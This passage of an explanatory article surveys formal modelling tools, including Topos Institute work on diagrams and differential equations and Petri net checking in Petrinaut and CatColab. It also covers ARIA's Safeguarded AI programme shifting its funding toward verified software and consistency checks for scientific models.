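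In November the Topos Institute published a post on using "model migration" to derive differential equations from food chains. This is closer to relating formalisms, but mistakes in a diagram carry over to the equations derived from it, as in Vangheluwe's translations.

Writing a model formally may help even when there is no second model to compare it with. Hosgood (2026), in *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 1*, turned a system of differential equations into a diagram and found that this helped expose hidden assumptions. *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 2* (Topos Institute, 2026) acknowledges that the process can be fiddly and error-prone even for a small model.

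A team working on coloured Petri nets, in which tokens carry data, is closer to a working check. The team's own progress report on Manifund, *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, describes a method that checks such models by random simulation. The method is already available to users of Petrinaut, a Petri net editor, and CatColab can import Petrinaut's nets experimentally. It checks a model's behaviour, so it would not catch a wrong cooling figure.

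ARIA has moved from reactors to software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI systems were improving too fast to justify funding a team to train specialised ones. The programme moved the £18 million for that work into tools, had allocated all its tooling money by May 2026, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. In December 2026 Ammann's programme was inviting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team would then attack the software.

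Ammann still lists scientific models as an application, but she thinks verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness for subjects such as climate and epidemics. Consistency checks would catch a model that contradicts itself or the data.
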